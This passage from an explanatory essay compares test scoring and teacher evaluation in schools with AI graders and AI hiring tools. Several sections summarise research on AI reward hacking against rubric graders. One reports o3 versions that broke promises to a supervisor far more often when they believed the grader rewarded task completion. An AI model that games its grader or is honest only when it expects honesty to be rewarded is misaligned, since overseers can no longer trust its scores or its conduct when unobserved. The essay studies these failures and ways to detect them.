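The state should have had a chance of finding the fault through its checks. If all the affected essays were in grades 3 to 8 and people checked a random 10 percent, they would have marked about 140 of them. Those essays would have been mixed in with tens of thousands of other checked essays, where human and machine marks often differ slightly. Reviewers could easily miss them if they looked only at average agreement. Flagging every gap of four points or more would make them much more likely to find a zero that should have been a six.

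The teacher could find and report the error because she had the essays and the marks, knew her students' work and had time before the results became final. A rejected job applicant usually has none of these advantages. The teacher's complaint also helped students far beyond her class, because the contractor looked for every essay with the same fault instead of correcting only the ones she had reported.

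### Appeals that can only raise a score

Texas lets a district or parent appeal an automatically marked essay by asking for a person to mark it again. The request costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises, and the score cannot fall. In 2025 Dallas's school district appealed 5,420 tests, and 35 percent got a higher score, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, scores had changed on 28 percent of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted by late July.

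These figures do not show that the engine gets 28 or 35 percent of marks wrong, because districts choose which tests to appeal and pick those that look too low. Since Texas does not allow an appeal to lower a score, the figures also leave out cases where the second marker would have given a lower mark. Suppose two markers give the same mark 40 percent of the time, and the second is higher 30 percent of the time and lower 30 percent. Under the Texas rule, 30 percent of appeals would succeed even if the two markers were equally good.

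A group of Texas districts sued over the state's school ratings and used the successful appeals as evidence against automated marking. The appeals court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that marking an answer again shows whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which was right. His point is fair for small differences but less convincing for the third-grade appeals in Dallas, where 85 percent of about 450 succeeded and nearly 40 percent of the scores rose by at least four points out of ten. Texas could settle the question by having several experienced markers assess a random sample without seeing the earlier marks.

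At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, appeals moved seven students from failing the English test to passing, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. But the school's principal, Ben Jones, doubted that many of its mostly low-income parents would risk the $50 fee for an unchanged score. The Dallas district could take that risk for everyone. At that rate, its appeals would have cost about $176,000.

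An appeal that can only raise a score also gives people who appeal an advantage over those who don't. If the private school reran Ms Reyes's application once on request and kept the higher score, her chance of reaching 65 would rise from 27 to 47 percent, with no change in her application.

Texas has since made some of its re-marking automatic. Since December 2025, a person has re-marked essays when the student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law requires this only from 2027–28, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. These students no longer need a parent or district willing to pay for a re-mark. The rule would not help a student whose essay got zero instead of six and who ended up several points below the next level, so the state still needs an ordinary appeal.

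Even a simple scoring rule can be wrong for thousands of people. In September 2026, Texas raised the scores of about 27,200 students after experts reviewed their one-word and short-phrase answers, The Texas Tribune reported. A simple rule, rather than the essay engine, had marked these answers. For example, the rule accepted only "first", while experts might also accept "ferst". The state corrected the students' scores and their schools' ratings without waiting for appeals.

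A student can still benefit from a corrected mark months later, but correcting a job applicant's score does little good once someone else has the job. The applicant may have to seek compensation in court, which takes much longer. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and on 9 March 2027 the judge will hear arguments on whether applicants can pursue their claims as a group.

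## What happened once the scores carried consequences

Much of the evidence that value-added scores predict students' results comes from schools where little depended on the scores. Teachers who could lose their jobs over a low score have a strong reason to raise it, and they can do that without teaching better. AI training creates a similar problem because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. A rise in scores after the stakes increase is therefore weak evidence of improvement, so researchers have had to look for gains on measures that weren't rewarded.

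### Campbell's law in the classroom

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to track. Researchers now call this Campbell's law. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to their students' test gains. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought test scores were useful while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost their value once the scores became the aim.

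In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported measuring this loss directly in a large district that had switched from one commercial test to another. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave some students the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and scores were about half a school year lower than when it had been the official test. Most of the recovery on the new test therefore came from familiarity with that test rather than better mathematics.

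Value-added scores can hide this kind of inflation because they compare teachers with one another. If every teacher coached students equally well for the test, the ranking would stay the same even though students had learned less of everything else. If only some teachers coached, they would rank above colleagues who had spent the time on more useful teaching.

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) gives examples of coaching. In two districts, teachers stopped asking students to write and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Some teachers in Arizona set mathematics problems only in the format of one test.

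In the 1990s, Chicago began holding back students with low scores and putting weak schools on probation. Brian Jacob found that scores on the official test rose sharply, but younger students did no better on a state test without those consequences. Schools also placed more students in special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

Some teachers cheated. Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms where scores jumped and then fell the next year, and where students' answer sheets shared unlikely runs of answers. In 2003 they estimated that adults had cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that even small increases in the stakes produced more cheating. In Atlanta, where the pressure came from targets for schools rather than value-added scores, state investigators named 178 educators at 44 schools in a 2011 report on cheating.

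With value-added scores, cheating also harms the next teacher. Suppose a third-grade teacher raises a student's score by ten points by changing answers. If the model gives last year's score a weight of 0.8, its prediction for fourth grade will be eight points too high, and the fourth-grade teacher, Ms Reyes, will appear to have set the student back by eight points.

Principals can also change who teaches whom. Jason Grissom, Demetra Kalogrides and Susanna Loeb found that elementary schools in one large district tended to move less effective teachers into the early grades, where no state test counted. Children in those grades learned less as a result. Researchers have much less evidence on whether principals rearranged class lists to improve particular teachers' value-added scores.

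### A contest with a new test every year

Barlevy and Neal proposed a bonus scheme that would make coaching less rewarding. At the end of the year, the district ranks each student against all the others who started the year at the same level in a comparable class. A student at the 70th percentile did at least as well as 70 percent of these peers, so the teacher gets credit for outperforming the teachers of similar students in 70 percent of the comparisons. The district adds up these percentiles for the whole class and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

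The bonus can be set so that a teacher's reward for extra learning equals its value to the district. Suppose an extra point of learning raises the chance of winning a contest by 2 percentage points, and the district values that extra learning at $5. If the bonus for a student ranges from zero to $250, the extra point earns the teacher an average of 0.02 × $250, or $5. The reward is the same for strong and weak students, so teachers have no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark.

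The scheme guards against coaching mainly by using only ranks. To measure growth on a fixed scale, a testing agency has to repeat some questions or formats from year to year, and teachers can prepare students for those. A ranking needs no common scale, so every test can be completely new. The district can track long-term progress with a separate test that has no consequences. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, argues that one test can hardly serve both purposes.

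A randomised trial supports the scheme as a way to pay teachers. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to one of three bonus formulas. Students did better on tests when bonuses depended on Barlevy and Neal's percentiles than when they depended on the class's average score or average gain, and the improvement was spread across students of different abilities. The trial compared only bonus formulas, so it is not direct evidence that fresh tests prevent coaching. Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does not address outright cheating or skills, such as creativity, that the test leaves out.

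### Scores that rise while quality falls

AI developers can detect score inflation as it happens. They can pause training at any point and have a separate grader, one not used in training, mark the system's answers.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions. A cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had both this grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, mark answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model, both scores on the medical questions rose at first, but the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's kept rising to 72 percent. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 percent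 by step 600.

Sonnet can make mistakes too, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how much of the apparent improvement was false. But if Sonnet were merely stricter, its score would have been lower throughout and would still have risen with the other.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated faults in the grader from faults in the checklist. They trained one model against GPT-4o-mini and another against a stronger grader. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria for which answers had just begun to receive credit, and a panel of three leading models checked whether the answers met them. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. The wrongly credited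 answers usually met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

A better grader did not make up for an incomplete checklist. For the medical model trained against the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the checklist. Without the checklist, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

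The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted material. The trained model's answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. The grader applied the checklist quite accurately, so this was a failure of construct validity. AI graders often favour long answers, so that bias cannot explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. But all the assessors were AI models, and the researchers trained each version only once.

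The inflation can be large. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a set of answers from a training run averaged 0.83 under the original grading, but only 0.42 when a model regraded them with instructions to look out for unearned credit.

### Models that side with their grader

A system can learn a grader's quirks without any concept of a grader. Some systems now also reason about who is grading them and what would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such reasoning affects behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

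Training on invented documents gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
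|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed because it believed that honesty would score well.

The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader supposedly wanted a different style of code from the users or developers. The models increasingly followed the grader during training. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more suggestible. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and safety training might have weakened it.

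If a model is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, a good result on an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading. Teachers can also behave differently when observed, but a district can at least check what their students know a year later.

### Washington's gains and the national average

The best-known evidence that consequences can nevertheless improve teaching comes from Washington, DC, which introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009. Teachers received a rating from 100 to 400. Those below 250 faced dismissal if they did not improve within a year, and those at 350 or above could earn bonuses of up to $25,000. Value-added scores made up half the rating for the minority of teachers who had them, and classroom observations counted most for the rest.

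*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers just above and just below these cut-offs. A teacher at 249 is probably no worse than one at 251, so any later difference between them is likely to come from the consequences. The threat of dismissal raised the share of low-rated teachers who chose to leave by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than 50 percent. Those who stayed improved their ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. Teachers at the upper cut-off, who could earn a large permanent raise, improved by 0.24.

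These improvements were in the IMPACT rating itself, which teachers had the most reason to raise. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, also decided that the 2013 paper did not meet its standards, because it lacked the information needed to check whether the teachers being compared had been similar at the start. A later study by Melinda Adnot and colleagues measured students' test results instead. When a low-rated teacher left and Washington hired a replacement, results in that grade rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. This is better evidence, although the same tests counted toward some teachers' ratings.

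The rest of the country saw no such gains on average. States introduced their new evaluation systems in different years, so *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) compared how results changed in states that had already made the reform and in those that had not. The Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* reports that the data covered 44 states and Washington, DC. The average effect was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.017 standard deviations in achievement. The Hechinger Report wrote that an early version of the study found student performance rose in about six states and fell in about six others. Some of that spread would appear by chance in any comparison of so many states.

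RAND, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about a programme partly funded by the Gates Foundation in three school districts and four groups of charter schools. The sites spent about $575 million over several years on new teacher evaluations and on using the results in staffing decisions. RAND found no consistent improvement in students' achievement or graduation rates compared with similar schools. The sites dismissed very few teachers for poor performance.

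### Why the results differ

The studies reached different results partly because they measured different things. Dee and Wyckoff estimated the effect on teachers at a cut-off, where the incentives were strongest, while Bleiberg and colleagues estimated the effect on all students, most of whose teachers were never in danger of losing their jobs.

A rough calculation shows that dismissing a few teachers does little to raise average scores. Suppose a state replaces the 1 percent of teachers with the lowest value-added scores with average teachers. If the scores follow a normal curve, the dismissed teachers average 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. With a reliability of 0.4, much of that shortfall is noise, and their true effects average 2.67 × √0.4, or 1.69, standard deviations below the mean. If one standard deviation of teachers' true effects equals 0.15 on the students' scale, their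 classes gain 0.25. But only one student in a hundred is in these classes, so the average gain across all students in the first year is 0.0025. Replacing 5 percent of teachers would raise it to about 0.01, still too small for the national study to rule out. In practice, Kraft and Gilmour found that most states gave hardly anyone the lowest rating.

An earlier version of the national study, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), suggests further explanations. Political opposition weakened the reforms, and states could not control how thousands of districts carried them out. Many schools lacked the staff to evaluate people well, and methods that had worked in one place did not necessarily work elsewhere. States also made teaching less secure and less satisfying without raising pay to compensate, which may have discouraged good people from teaching. Koedel and colleagues credit Rothstein with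 the point that an evaluation policy has to allow for its effect on who wants to teach. Washington was unusual in several of these respects because it was a single district with strong political backing and large bonuses.

Other states may have needed more than stricter systems. Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that more rigorous designs did better, though few states had a system as strict in practice as Washington's.

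Julie Cullen, Cory Koedel and Eric Parsons compared teacher departures in Houston before and after the district adopted its new evaluation system. Weak teachers were already more likely to leave, and the system strengthened this pattern, mainly among the lowest-performing fifth and especially in low-achieving schools. But the researchers calculated that the change in the workforce was too small to have a detectable effect on students' achievement.

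Many more low-rated teachers have left since the state took over the district. Community Impact reported, from the district's own figures, that 230 of the 287 teachers rated "unsatisfactory" in 2024–25 did not return the following year, while 89 percent of the top-rated group returned. These ratings came from the district's previous rating system. Departures now follow the ratings closely, but the figures don't show whether the ratings picked out the right people or whether students learned more afterwards.

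### Whether the top-scored answer is a better one

Developers often have a system write several answers to a question and let an AI grader choose one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how much this helps, using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data:

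recovery = (grader's choice − random choice) ÷ (best answer − random choice)

Each term is the average quality of the answer chosen that way. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent, so choosing by its scores captured about a fifth of the possible gain. For example, if random choices averaged 0.74 and the best answers 0.90, GPT-5's choices would average about 0.77. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

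The usual check would have looked much better, since GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But most of the variation was between questions, some of which had four good answers and some four poor ones. A grader can notice that difference without being able to tell apart the four answers to a single question. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons, which left the choice to chance.

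Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent on 7,000 pairs. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made both figures higher than they would be in ordinary use. The improvement was less consistent with four answers than with two, and direct comparison also tends to make self-preference worse.

Using a grader to choose answers can even make results worse. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a test in which a grader picked one of four answers to each of 30 factual questions. The grader picked the right answer three times. Taking the most common answer would have been right six times, and always taking the first answer would have been right four times. With so few questions, these differences could be chance, but the comparison costs almost nothing, and a developer should run it before paying for a grader.

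### AI interviews and what happened to the applicants

In the largest hiring experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive.

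An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), gives increases of 18 percent in applicants who started work and 17 percent in those still there after 30 days. These figures are almost equal, so the extra hires seem to have been about as likely to stay as anyone else. The firm filled more posts from the same applicants without a visible loss of quality. The AI agent's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that about 7 percent of the interviews had technical faults and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them. People did all the grading, so the experiment supports AI as an interviewer but does not test it as a grader.

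*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, in which AI did produce ratings. The researchers had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs complete an AI interview and randomly decided whether the recruiter would see the AI's report on each applicant. Hiring managers who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports passed 46 percent of the candidates shortlisted with a report and 29 percent of those shortlisted without one. The margin of error is wide, putting the difference between about 1 and 34 percentage points. The study measured whether candidates passed another interview, not how they performed in the job. Two of the four researchers work at the company that sells the tool. About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it.

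Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared a commercial AI tool with professional recruiters. Both scored about 1,000 recorded interviews with applicants for American technology jobs. A year later the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of each outcome for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher.

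| Outcome after a year | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, for those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI tool's scores were the better predictor each time, and it also rated women and underrepresented minorities higher than the recruiters did. But its scores explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job. The tool's advantage over the recruiters in prediction was clearly larger than chance only for job titles, which the researchers had not planned in advance to test. Most of the largest American companies use the same tool, so its scores may partly predict whom other employers' software will favour. Finding a new job is also weak evidence of how well someone would have done in the job they were rated for.

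The recorded interviews also discouraged applicants. Only 40 percent completed one, while 85 percent of those who faced no interview at this stage continued. Well-qualified applicants dropped out too, and women slightly more often than men. A better grader has limited use for an employer if many of the best applicants leave before it can score them.

### Fresh tests, hidden questions and outcome audits

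For teachers, fresh tests detected score inflation well. Koretz used the old test and Jacob used the state test, and both found that part of the official gain was not real. Barlevy and Neal proposed rating teachers with completely new tests each year, but American states never did this, so it is less certain whether fresh tests also prevent coaching.

Detection is much easier with AI graders, since a developer can have a different grader mark answers to new questions during training and stop when the scores begin to fall. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, that would have meant stopping at around step 240 instead of 600. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They measured how far the system's ordinary answers differed from those it would write if given the checklist. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving.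 If a second grader is used, it has to stay out of the training, because its score becomes another target if a developer tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one it scores highest.

Hiding the next test's questions gave schools only partial protection, because teachers could still drill students in its format. Yang and colleagues tried something comparable by leaving a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. On the science questions, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak in the best case, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were left out. The omitted criteria returned in later steps, so the system could still learn to satisfy all of them. Keeping some criteria out of training altogether would be a better check, but even that may fail if the system has learned to predict what graders like in general.

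Americans learned the most about teacher evaluation from outcome audits, but the audits came late. The national study first appeared in December 2021, after many states had abandoned the policy. AI developers can often get results sooner, for example by checking whether a program still works after a month of use. An employer that uses an AI grader to screen applicants has to wait to see how new staff perform. It normally learns nothing about the applicants it rejected, so it can't tell from its records whether the grader is turning away good people.

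The remedy is to hire some applicants by lottery from all those who meet the basic requirements, regardless of their scores, and compare them with the high scorers. If 70 percent of high scorers and 60 percent of the others stayed for a year, the employer would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large company could hire that many, but the private school that rejected Ms Reyes would have to rely on a vendor that pooled results from many schools.
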